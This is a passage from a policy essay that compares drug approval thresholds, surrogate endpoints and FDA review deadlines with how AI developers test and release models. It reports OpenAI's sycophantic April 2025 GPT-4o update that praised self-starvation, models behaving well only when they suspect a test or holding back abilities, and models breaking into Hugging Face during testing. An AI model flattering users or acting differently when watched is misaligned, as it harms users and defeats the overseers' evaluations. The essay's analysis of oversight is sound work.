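The trial itself adds to the harm, because some volunteers take the drug even if it is useless, and each extra volunteer delays it for everyone else if it works. In a trial of a given size, lowering α, the chance of approving a useless drug, raises β, the chance of rejecting a useful one. The best compromise therefore depends on how c₂, the harm to a patient of going without a useful drug, compares with c₁, the harm of taking a useless one.

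Montazerhodjat and Lo scored both harms from 0 for full health to 1 for death, using American data from 2010. They gave side effects a score of 0.07 for every drug. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71, about ten times as much, so rejecting a useful drug for it is far worse than approving a useless one. Prostate cancer, which has better treatments, scored only 0.05. In the 2019 version, the best value of α was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these estimates, the usual 2.5% is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer.

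The figure for pancreatic cancer is the chance that a useless drug passes, not the share of approved drugs that are useless. That share also depends on what companies submit. With the 2015 figures, about 22% of approved pancreatic drugs would be useless if half of all candidates worked. If only one candidate in ten worked and officials kept the same threshold, about 72% would be. The best threshold is also very sensitive to this assumption. Montazerhodjat and Lo found that raising the assumed chance that a drug works from 50% to 60% nearly doubles the best threshold, to 51.2%.

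A lax threshold may also attract worse drugs, as *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) argues. A company with a useless drug will pay for a trial if the chance of passing, multiplied by the revenue it expects from approval, exceeds the trial's cost. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) puts that cost at $200 million. If an approved drug would earn $1 billion, testing a useless one is profitable on average when its chance of passing is above 20%, and the threshold for pancreatic cancer allows a higher chance than that. This is a serious objection to applying the result mechanically, though it matters less for drugs that would earn little.

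Accelerated approval changes what a trial measures, but Montazerhodjat and Lo saw no sign in the FDA's published descriptions that it relaxes the statistical threshold. The agency has since moved a little closer to their view. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), new draft guidance allows the FDA and a company, in specific cases, to agree on a trial without a fixed limit on false positives if they justify the design in other ways.

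### A threshold for early release

The central idea also works for products other than drugs, and a simple invented example shows how. Suppose that a product gives each early user a benefit b if it works and does each of them harm h if it does not. Let p be the probability that it works. Compared with waiting, early release brings an expected benefit of p × b and an expected harm of (1 − p) × h. Release pays when the benefit is larger, which happens when:

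p > h / (b + h)

Suppose a product that works gives a user 0.3 years of life (b) and one that fails takes away 0.1 (h). The probability of success above which early release is worthwhile is then 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25. The product can be almost three times as likely to fail as to work, because success would help users three times as much as failure would hurt them. If the disease were worse and b rose to 0.9, the threshold would fall to 0.1. AIDS patients made this argument in 1988, and Isakov and colleagues reach the same conclusion through a longer analysis.

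So far the users bear all the harm. Now add an expected third-party harm e of 0.1 years of life for each user, which other people suffer whether or not the product works for the user. The threshold becomes:

p > (h + e) / (b + h)

The product must now have at least a 0.5 probability of working (0.2 / 0.4), although nothing has changed for the people who use it.

Users who understand the risk and want the product anyway can consent to h, the harm that they alone would suffer, and this gives the developer a good reason to weigh that harm less. But they cannot consent to e on behalf of people who never agreed to it. Even if users are so willing to take risks that the developer ignores h completely, the threshold falls only from 0.5 to e / b, or about 0.33. If e is as large as b, release never produces a net benefit, even if the product is certain to work and every user wants it.

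For most drugs e is small, so patients' wishes can reasonably carry great weight. But e is seldom zero, because other people usually help to pay. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access to cancer drugs cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, including $11.9 billion for uses with no survival benefit, and they warn that such spending may raise premiums or displace better treatments. With frontier AI models, e can be the main concern, as it was with the cyber risk from Anthropic's Fable 5. A petition from a million eager users would show that b is large for them, and perhaps that they do not mind h, but it would contain no information about e.

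Estimating e is also very hard when the harm is rare but enormous. Suppose a model has a million users and a one-in-100 chance of causing an accident in which other people lose ten million years of life. The expected loss is 100,000 years, which gives the same e of 0.1 per user and the same threshold of 0.5. If the chance is one in 1,000, e is 0.01 and the threshold drops to about 0.28. If it is three in 100, e is 0.3 and the threshold rises to 1, so the developer should not release the model at all. Nobody has seen enough comparable releases to tell these probabilities apart, so the developer must rely on judgement for the most important number, and revenue and competition give it reasons to choose a low one.

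### Third parties who lose from delay

Supporters of faster AI releases can reply that delay hurts third parties too. A model that finds flaws in software could help a hospital or power company repair its systems before criminals break in. If the developer holds the model back and a break-in happens, patients and customers suffer from a delay they never agreed to. Some drugs also protect third parties, such as the HIV drugs that prevent mothers from passing the virus to their babies.

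The reply is correct, and the formula can include it by subtracting d, the third-party harm that release prevents per user. The threshold becomes (h + e − d) / (b + h). If d is 0.1, it cancels e, and the threshold returns to 0.25. If d is larger than e, third parties benefit on balance from early release, and a developer who considers only the model's dangers will wait too long.

But a developer who relies on d needs evidence for it, just as a critic does for e. Both often come from the same ability, because a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. The balance depends on who acts faster. Attackers may need only one flaw, while defenders have to repair many systems, some of which they can't easily take offline. Developers can often give the model to defenders such as hospitals, utilities and software companies before the public gets it. Most of d may then arrive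 without a general release, and the case for one has to rest on the remaining benefit.

### When release ends the study

The formula compares releasing now with waiting, but it leaves out what people learn in the meantime. If the invented product causes no third-party harm and p is 0.4, release is the better choice under the formula, because p is above the threshold of 0.25. If a new group of 100,000 people used the product each year for five years, each year's group could expect to gain 6,000 years of life in total.

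If release ends the study, nobody finds out whether the product works, and the total over five years is 30,000. If the developer instead waits one year for a conclusive study and releases the product only if it works, the first group gets nothing, but the expected total is 48,000 because later users no longer risk taking a product that fails. The best choice is to release the product at once and still finish the study within a year, which yields 54,000. Each further year the study takes after release lowers that total by 6,000, so a two-year study removes the advantage over waiting.

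In reality the answer often takes longer than that. The five cancer approvals that Parikh and colleagues examined lasted a median of 46 months before withdrawal. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports an average of five years for 23 withdrawn approvals that had rested on trials with no comparison group. These delays weaken any defence of early approval that assumes a prompt correction, but they don't prove that the FDA should have waited, because real drugs have different benefits and harms from the invented product.

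The first trial of AZT had striking results, but it ended too soon to show that HIV quickly becomes resistant to the drug when it is taken alone. Most patients fell ill again once that happened. Ellen Cooper, the FDA medical officer who reviewed AZT, warned in 1987 that an approved drug is "very difficult to withdraw", according to POZ's *Upping the Ante*. Years later, Harrington and his fellow AIDS activists tried to protect the follow-up study of saquinavir by asking that it be well under way before the FDA approved the drug.

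Losing the comparison matters less when a drug's effect is very large. In the main imatinib trial, most patients in the comparison group switched to imatinib after a median of nine months, which made it harder to measure how much longer the drug kept people alive. By then hardly anyone needed a more exact figure. But when a drug might add two months of life, only a careful comparison can show whether it adds any.

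An AI developer can keep studying a model after release, and usage data may quickly reveal common faults, but it is much less useful for detecting rare disasters. In the invented example, even a model with a three-in-100 chance of causing the accident would probably not cause it, so the absence of an accident after release would do little to show that the risk had been worth taking.

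## Choosing the evidence for a provisional release

Officials and developers who don't wait for final results have to rely on an earlier measurement, and the choice of measurement matters a lot. Drug researchers have learned from failures which kinds of early evidence tend to mislead. AI developers have a similar problem because nobody can directly measure before release how much harm a model will do.

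### When a surrogate endpoint predicts the outcome

A good surrogate lies on the causal path between the treatment and the outcome, so the drug helps patients by changing the surrogate. Blood pressure is a good surrogate for strokes partly because high pressure damages arteries.

Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack once looked like a similar case. Patients who had many of them were more likely to die, and drugs could suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave 755 such patients one of two suppressing drugs and 743 a placebo. Researchers stopped the trial after following patients for an average of ten months because those on the drugs had 2.5 times the risk of dying, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review. In its 1992 rule, the FDA said a surrogate can mislead because the measurement may have no causal link with the outcome, or because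 the drug may help less and harm more than expected, which only a large, long trial would reveal.

A surrogate can also mislead even when patients who do well on it live longer. Suppose 100 patients take an old cancer drug. Tumours shrink in 20 of them, who live 24 months, while the other 80 live 12, so the average is 14.4 months. A new drug shrinks tumours in 40 of 100 patients. If shrinkage prolongs life, the average rises to 16.8 months. But perhaps the 20 long survivors had a slower cancer and would have lived 24 months anyway, while the 20 extra patients whose tumours shrink still live only 12. The average then stays at 14.4 months. Patients in the new trial whose tumours shrank would still live 18 months on average and the others 12, so a doctor who saw only those figures would wrongly conclude that the new drug prolongs life.

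Statisticians therefore compare whole trials as well as individual patients. For each earlier trial they take the treatment's effect on the surrogate, s, and its effect on the outcome, t, and fit a line:

t = a + b × s

The coefficient of determination, R², is the share of the variation in t between trials that the line accounts for. The surrogate result in a similar new trial is a good guide to the outcome if R² is close to 1, and almost no guide if it is close to 0. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from cancer with R² values across nearly the whole range.

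| Cancer | Surrogate | Outcome | Trials (patients) | R² (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, drugs before surgery | No cancer left at surgery | Time without relapse or death | 12 (11,955) | 0.03 (0–0.25) |
| Breast (HER2-positive), drugs after surgery | Time without relapse or death | Survival | 8 (21,480) | 0.85 (0.67–1.00) |
| Advanced colorectal, older trials | Time before the cancer grows | Survival | 10 (1,744) | 0.98 (0.88–1.00) |
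| Advanced colorectal, newer trials | Time before the cancer grows | Survival | 22 (16,762) | 0.46 (0.24–0.68) |

In the trials with an R² of 0.03, patients with no cancer left at surgery later relapsed or died at less than half the rate of other patients. But treatments that cleared the cancer by surgery in more patients did not predictably delay relapse. The FDA still accepts the absence of cancer at surgery as a surrogate for accelerated approval. Buyse and colleagues call that position clinically tenable but ambiguous, because the trials have not shown that a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on relapse.

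The colorectal figures show that a good surrogate can lose its value. When patients had few options after their first drug stopped working, the time before the cancer grew predicted survival almost perfectly. With more drugs available, a patient whose cancer grows early can switch treatment and may live as long as other patients. Buyse and colleagues say switching treatment is arguably the main reason surrogates fail. They also warn that results from older drugs may not apply to a drug that works in a new way.

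Officials cannot demand a full record of earlier trials for every surrogate, because accelerated approval exists for surrogates with less evidence behind them. But they can ask how strong the known link is between the surrogate and patients' outcomes. Companies and reviewers often leave this out. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined cancer appraisals by NICE, which advises England's health service on what to pay for, and found the strength of the link stated for only 6 of 37 surrogates. The same uncertainty later divided experts over eteplirsen, which the FDA approved based on levels of a muscle protein called dystrophin, and aducanumab, which it approved based on the removal of amyloid from the brain.

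### CD4 counts and the approval of didanosine

There was good reason to think that CD4 counts affected survival, because people with HIV fall ill as they run out of these cells. In February 1991 an FDA panel called the count an acceptable main endpoint but "not a complete surrogate marker", according to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet.

When Bristol-Myers Squibb applied that spring to sell didanosine, its evidence was weak. The company pooled 170 patients from early safety trials and compared them with placebo patients from older trials of AZT. The CD4 count had risen by half and stayed up for four weeks in 22% of the company's patients. FDA officials and their advisory committee were unconvinced, so the agency took the unusual step of pulling interim results on 412 patients from larger trials that federal researchers were still running. The average count rose from 120 to 151 in 12 weeks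 in one didanosine group and from 106 to 128 in 24 weeks in another. It fell from 107 to 89 among patients who stayed on AZT. Pink Sheet's *BRISTOL-MYERS SQUIBB's VIDEX (ddI) RECOMMENDED FOR APPROVAL IN TREATING AIDS* reports that the new figures persuaded the committee. Six of its eight voting members backed the drug for adults who could not tolerate AZT or no longer benefited from it.

Pressure from patients had clearly sped up the review. Kessler (1991) told the committee that the FDA had "learned much from the AIDS community", and the agency finished its review in 180 days instead of the usual 20 months or more. It also accepted a less certain kind of evidence than survival. But its reviewers insisted on better data than the company had offered, and when they approved didanosine in October 1991, the trials that could prove them wrong were already well advanced. The company agreed to withdraw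 the drug if those trials failed, Usdin reported in the trade paper BioWorld. More than 23,000 patients had by then taken it through an expanded access programme, so many of those who most wanted the drug did not need the approval to get it.

The main follow-up result came within a year. In *A Controlled Trial Comparing Continued Zidovudine with Didanosine*, Kahn and colleagues (1992) randomly assigned 913 people who had already taken AZT (also called zidovudine) to stay on it or switch to one of two doses of didanosine. Of those who stayed on AZT, 125 of 304 (41%) died or developed a new AIDS illness, compared with 94 of 298 (32%) on the lower dose of didanosine and 115 of 311 (37%) on the higher dose. Both doses raised CD4 counts, but only the lower dose was clearly better than AZT. Pink Sheet noted that people who already had AIDS when they entered the trial lived no longer on didanosine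 than on AZT.

The CD4 count had therefore correctly suggested that the drug would help, and the advisory committee confirmed its support by seven votes to two, according to BioWorld. But the count had not shown which dose to use or which patients would live longer. The difference in results between the two doses could be due to chance, since each group had only about 300 people.

### How Concorde weakened the case for CD4 counts

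The Concorde trial tested whether people with HIV but no symptoms should start AZT at once. Doctors in Britain, Ireland and France enrolled 1,749 people and gave 877 AZT and 872 a placebo. The placebo group were to start AZT only when they fell ill, but from October 1989 doctors could also start a patient on AZT if the patient's CD4 count stayed low. Half of the participants were in the trial for more than 3.3 years.

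*Concorde* (1994), by the trial's coordinating committee, compared immediate with deferred treatment. After three months, the median CD4 count had risen by 20 in the immediate group and fallen by 9 in the deferred group, and the gap of about 30 cells lasted for at least three years. Yet estimated three-year survival was 92% with immediate treatment and 94% with deferred treatment, and 18% of each group developed AIDS or died within three years. Altogether, 96 people died in the immediate group and 76 in the deferred group, a difference that could be due to chance. If the researchers had used a drop in CD4 count as the main outcome, they might have stopped the trial early and announced a benefit that did not exist.

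People with low CD4 counts were still much more likely to fall ill, which *Concorde* treats as beyond dispute. The mistake was to assume that a drug that raised the count would lower the risk by a corresponding amount. *Concorde* suggests that AZT may have moved poorly functioning cells into the blood, or that the rise was too small and brief to matter.

Treatment changes of the kind Buyse and colleagues describe may also have contributed, by narrowing the difference in survival. Doctors used CD4 counts to decide when to treat, and 335 people in the deferred group began drugs to prevent a common AIDS pneumonia, compared with 278 in the immediate group. Of the deferred group, 418 eventually took AZT. But people in the deferred group spent only 16% of their time before illness on AZT, against 81% in the immediate group, so a large and lasting benefit would probably still have been visible.

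Concorde showed that a modest rise in CD4 count was weak evidence for treating healthier people, who had more to lose from side effects. It did not show that AZT was useless to people with AIDS, or that the FDA was wrong about didanosine. Participants' demands affected this trial too. The coordinating committee ended the blinded phase in March 1993 because of "considerable pressure from participants and physicians", especially those who wanted to consider other drugs. By then the trial had run long enough to test whether early treatment helped. If the same pressure had ended the blinded phase two years earlier, doctors could have had little evidence beyond the CD4 result.

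Other drugs had a similar problem. An FDA committee recommended accelerated approval of zalcitabine combined with AZT. One member told BioWorld that he was impressed by how much CD4 counts rose and how long the rises lasted. A later committee concluded that approval of the combination should end, but voted eleven to one for zalcitabine alone, according to Pink Sheet's *ROCHE’s HIVID (ddC) IS EQUIVALENT TO ddI AS MONOTHERAPY*. After Concorde, a committee recommended another HIV drug, stavudine. One member defended the decision, saying that CD4 rises predict benefit reasonably well when there is also evidence that the drug acts against the virus. The Treatment Action Group replied that stavudine had shown no such activity at doses people could tolerate.

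### Gefitinib and the patients hidden in an average

After an initiative by President Clinton in 1996, the FDA relied more often on tumour shrinkage as evidence for accelerated approval of cancer drugs, as Sung describes. Across trials, the link between shrinkage and survival is usually weak or moderate, according to *Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy*, even though the two have an obvious connection.

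Gefitinib, a lung cancer drug sold as Iressa, received accelerated approval in 2003 because it had shrunk tumours in some patients, at a response rate the National Cancer Institute describes as modest. According to eviQ, an Australian guide to cancer treatments, 216 people took the drug in the trial behind the approval, and the analysis of its effect covered the 142 for whom two kinds of standard chemotherapy had failed or proved intolerable. Every patient took gefitinib, at one of two doses, so the trial could not show whether the drug helped them live longer.

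The ISEL trial gave gefitinib to 1,129 people and a placebo to 563. Tumours shrank significantly more with gefitinib, but median survival was 5.6 months with gefitinib and 5.1 with placebo, a difference that could have been due to chance. AstraZeneca, the manufacturer, later withdrew the drug in the United States.

Some patients had apparently gained much more than the average. HealthDay's *Iressa Doesn't Improve Odds Against Lung Cancer* (2005) reported that gefitinib seemed to add four months to median survival among patients of Asian origin and 2.8 months among people who had never smoked. Such subgroup results are often due to chance, but these had a biological explanation. Gefitinib blocks a protein called EGFR, and certain mutations that make a tumour depend on it are more common in both groups.

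In 2015 the FDA approved gefitinib again, but only for patients whose tumours had one of two kinds of EGFR mutation, and approved a laboratory test to identify those patients. According to the FDA's statistical review, the company again relied on a study without a comparison group, in which tumours shrank in half of the 106 patients. The medical journal AJMC reported that the agency also had supporting results from a trial comparing gefitinib with chemotherapy, in which patients taking gefitinib went longer before their cancer grew.

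The surrogate was much the same in 2003 and 2015, but by 2015 doctors knew whose tumours gefitinib was likely to affect. Patients who demanded it in 2003 could not have known whether they were in that group. If a drug adds ten months of life for one patient in ten and nothing for the rest, the average gain is one month, which a trial can easily miss. If the trial enrols only the patients who benefit, the average gain is ten months. An early measurement can therefore fail because the wrong people are taking the product, and the remedy may be a narrower release instead of a refusal.

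### What AI developers measure instead of harm

Before a release, AI developers rely mainly on benchmark scores, testers' findings and users' ratings. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that may measure how well a model writes code or how often it refuses to help with a weapon. Testers, who may be employees or outside specialists, talk to the model and look for failures that benchmarks don't cover. Ratings come from A/B tests, which are small trials in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one.

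Benchmarks, testers' judgements and user feedback can each act as a surrogate for safety, but each has a different weakness. A benchmark covers only the dangers its designers thought of. Testers are few, and their judgement is hard to quantify. Users can say whether they liked an answer, but they often cannot tell whether it was true or good for them, and they rarely see harm to anyone else.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a developer weighed these measures. In early 2025, the company's safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. It measured false statements and deception mainly to track progress, not to decide whether to release the model.

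### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

That April OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the model from flattering people.

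The benchmark results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. However, the release process had no test for it, nobody had told the testers to look for it, and some of them worried more about tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the favourable results and the testers' unease, and it launched because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

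The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes one case in which it praised self-starvation to a user posing as someone with an eating disorder. Users complained about the tone, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported. By Sunday OpenAI had enough evidence to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

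OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It said its tests had not been broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy and the A/B test had not measured it. In an earlier statement, it had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Both accounts come from the company, and outsiders cannot check the ratings, but OpenAI had little reason to invent a story in which managers launched despite a concern from its own experts.

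The ratings failed in a similar way to CD4 counts. People tend to like helpful answers, so in ordinary conversations a thumbs-up is some evidence of quality, but people also give a thumbs-up to flattery. Once OpenAI trained the model to get more of them, a higher rating no longer meant a better answer. The A/B test made this worse because it partly measured the same kind of approval that training had rewarded, so it was not an independent check.

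User demand contributed to this failure, though nobody had asked OpenAI to test less. Users in the A/B test only showed which version they preferred, and the company treated that preference as a reason to overrule its testers. A few days later, users' complaints helped get the update withdrawn. Their reactions over several days of ordinary use were more informative than their ratings of single answers.

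This case does not show that testers' hunches are usually right. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, and it has not said how often testers objected to one that turned out well. But listening to the testers would have done little harm, since checking for sycophancy might have delayed a minor update by days or weeks, and users already had a working version. OpenAI has since promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

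### Models that suspect a test

A drug acts the same way whether or not researchers are watching, but an AI model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. A model that behaves well only in those cases could pass every test, however many were added, and still cause harm after release.

A good result proves less if the model may have suspected it was being tested. Suppose evaluators run 1,000 tests and see no bad behaviour. If the tests resemble real use, the evaluators can be about 95% confident that the true rate of bad behaviour is below 0.3%, since the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. But if the model suspected a test in 900 cases, only the other 100 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the limit rises to about 3%. Even that may be too low, because the 100 cases are probably not typical and the model may have had suspicions that evaluators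 could not detect.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested generally weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If a model breaks into a practice network, it has the ability to do so, whatever it believed about the exercise, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or may have held back. Similarly, a lie in an honesty test is a warning, but good conduct by a model that suspects a test may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

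The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, says in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that safety increasingly depends on being able to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, universities and other organisations to assess how these abilities may change. If audits before release become less reliable, developers will have to rely more on monitoring and investigation, which gives them a stronger reason to begin with a release small enough to monitor closely.

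### Deciding what each measure can do

A measure should count towards release only when a good result indicates that serious harm is less likely. User ratings rarely meet that standard. They can show that people find a model useful, which counts as a benefit, but they should not override a safety warning. A burst of complaints, however, can justify stopping a release.

Expert testers' doubts should also be able to pause a provisional release, even if the testers can't quantify them. Finding nothing is weaker evidence than a doubt, especially if the testers had little time or did not know what to look for. The pause should give someone time to design a test for the doubt, but testers should not have a permanent veto, because one mistaken hunch could then block a useful product. If the doubt remains and the release goes ahead, a named person should have to explain why in writing.

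Tests of dangerous abilities can support a release if capable evaluators have tried hard to elicit those abilities and failed. The evaluators also need to look for signs that the model is holding back. Tests of a model's behavior deserve less weight the more often the model suspects it is being tested, though a bad result should still count in full.

The FDA can more safely accept an uncertain surrogate when the drug's effect on it is large, biology explains the effect, and a trial of the real outcome is already under way. Didanosine met the last condition better than gefitinib did. Gefitinib's first approval also rested on a modest effect, in a group of patients where doctors could not yet tell who was likely to respond.

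Any measure can stop working after people have come to rely on it. A developer should be suspicious when it has trained a model on the same signal it uses to judge the result, or when scores improve while experienced testers grow uneasy. Another warning sign is a measure that gives the same good result for versions that differ in practice, as CD4 counts did for the two doses of didanosine. A change in how people use the product is also a warning sign. OpenAI admitted that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and its release tests had not kept up.

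The safest time to settle these rules is before anyone has seen the results. When OpenAI decided how much its testers' unease should count, it already had favourable ratings and an update ready to launch, which made it easy to treat the unease as the weaker evidence.

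## Setting the testing period and the stages of release

Someone has to decide how long evaluators have to collect evidence and who may use the product in the meantime. The FDA has had deadlines for reviewing drugs since 1992, and researchers have studied what happened to the drugs it approved shortly before those deadlines. AI evaluators have less time and no fixed review period.

### Review deadlines for drugs

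Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992, the year of the accelerated approval rule. Drug companies began paying fees to the FDA, which used the money to hire reviewers and promised faster decisions in return. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, and fees covered about half of the $680 million it spent on reviewing them, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Priority drugs had a six-month deadline. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

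No law forces the FDA to meet these deadlines, and it can meet a deadline by rejecting a drug. But Congress has to renew the fee programme every few years, so an agency that often missed its targets would risk losing money and staff.

Patients were among the people who wanted the deadlines. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, name drug companies and people with diseases, especially organised groups of them, as the intended beneficiaries. For two decades, critics had complained more about the FDA being too slow than about it rejecting too many drugs. Demand from patients and drug companies therefore helped to limit how long reviewers could take.

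Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who had studied patient groups, examined how deadlines affected safety with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn. Their paper, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (New England Journal of Medicine, March 2008), compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind a label can carry. They first reported such problems in 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the others.

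Researchers often express such a comparison as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 14% chance gives odds of 0.14 / 0.86, or 0.163, and a 3% chance gives odds of 0.03 / 0.97, or 0.031, so the odds ratio is about 5.3.

The FDA objected that the study contained errors, and Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, wrote a letter in reply. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings, but said that the FDA's records were also missing many. In July he published corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of 226 others. These figures lowered the odds ratio to about 3.4.

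These percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. A rough calculation from those counts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 8. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its true size is very uncertain.

The deadline may also not be the cause, because drugs that raise difficult safety questions take longer to review and so may reach the deadline because they are risky. In 2012, Carpenter and his co-authors tried to account for this by studying a longer period and matching drugs that were otherwise similar. They again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before a deadline, but accepted that such a study cannot fully rule out other causes.

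Their explanation is plausible. A missed deadline is obvious at once, but a bad approval may take years to discover, and people may never trace it to haste. Records of advisory committee meetings suggested that the damage occurs late in a review, when officials should be settling the label warnings and the plan for managing risks. If so, quicker decisions harmed some of the patients who wanted them. Carpenter and colleagues add that deadlines could still do more good than harm if patients gain enough from the time saved.

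### How long evaluators get with an AI model

AI developers usually set their own launch dates and fit testing around them. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week, though OpenAI denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to test o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

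OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That is a good answer for tests that a computer can run and mark, but a weaker one for problems that people find by exploring. One of GPT-4's testers told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

By July 2026, some outside testers said they were getting days with a model instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several testers often have to share one connection to the model, with a limit on requests, so they can't make up for lost time by working faster. The article doesn't give the number of testers affected, and testers have an interest in asking for more access. Still, the complaint is much the same as in 2024 and 2025.

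Evaluators can rule out much less in a shorter testing period. Suppose the limit on requests allows 50 long tests a day. In 20 days evaluators can run 1,000 tests and, if they see no bad behaviour, conclude that its true rate is below about 0.3%. In three days they can run only 150 tests on the same model and, if they again see no bad behaviour, can conclude only that the rate is below 2%.

The FDA got money for more reviewers along with its deadlines, but outside AI evaluators have had to work faster while their costs have risen. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder hacking test would require him to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Evaluators also depend on the developer's goodwill. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, said, "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator who objects to a short testing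 period may worry about being denied access to the next model.

Some of the testing has to come before staff give a model access to tools or let it work for long periods on its own. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model can already cause harm during training or internal tests. A week before the Axios article, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. A longer testing period just before public launch would come too late to prevent such an accident.

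### The government's thirty days

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that could give government evaluators a testing period. It directed national security agencies and other officials to develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a developer that takes part may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners" that the two sides choose together. The partners then use the model to protect important computer systems before the public gets it.

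WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* explains that the order creates no licence, compulsory test or government veto, and that developers still decide when to launch. The thirty days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. The FDA's ten months is also a limit on the agency, but a company cannot sell its drug while it waits for an answer. The order would allow a developer to give evaluators three days and then launch regardless of what they found, though the export controls of that summer might make it hesitate.

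An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Trump was due to sign that version on 21 May with technology executives beside him, but he called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that some industry officials had wanted only 14 days.

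The person most clearly linked to the cut is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI czar and still advised it. According to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks secured the 30-day period and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it to be compulsory. It is less clear who persuaded Trump not to sign the May draft. Semafor credited Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. But according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*, Musk and Meta said the two executives had spoken to Trump only after he had decided. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

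The industry was divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured the voluntary vetting, according to Fortune (2026). An industry source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) raised a practical objection to the 90 days, asking whether developers could share a model with allied governments during that time so that they could run their own safety tests. Letting several governments test at once would have met this objection without shortening the period.

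Most of these accounts rely on unnamed sources, and none fully explains why the final figure was 30. But they consistently describe an argument among investors, executives and officials about regulation and competition with China. None mentions users wanting models sooner or customers asking for a shorter test, though executives may have had their customers in mind.

The government completed the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported. The administration later refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, despite an agreement the two had reached in September after a public records lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

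Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot judge whether 30 days is long enough. Carpenter could study the FDA's deadlines because the deadlines, approval dates and later warnings were public, and FDA staff could find his mistakes for the same reason. Nobody can do a similar study of AI models without knowing how long the government tested each one. The government could publish the number of days without revealing the contents of the tests, some of which may need to stay secret so that developers cannot train models to pass them.

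### Early access to unapproved drugs

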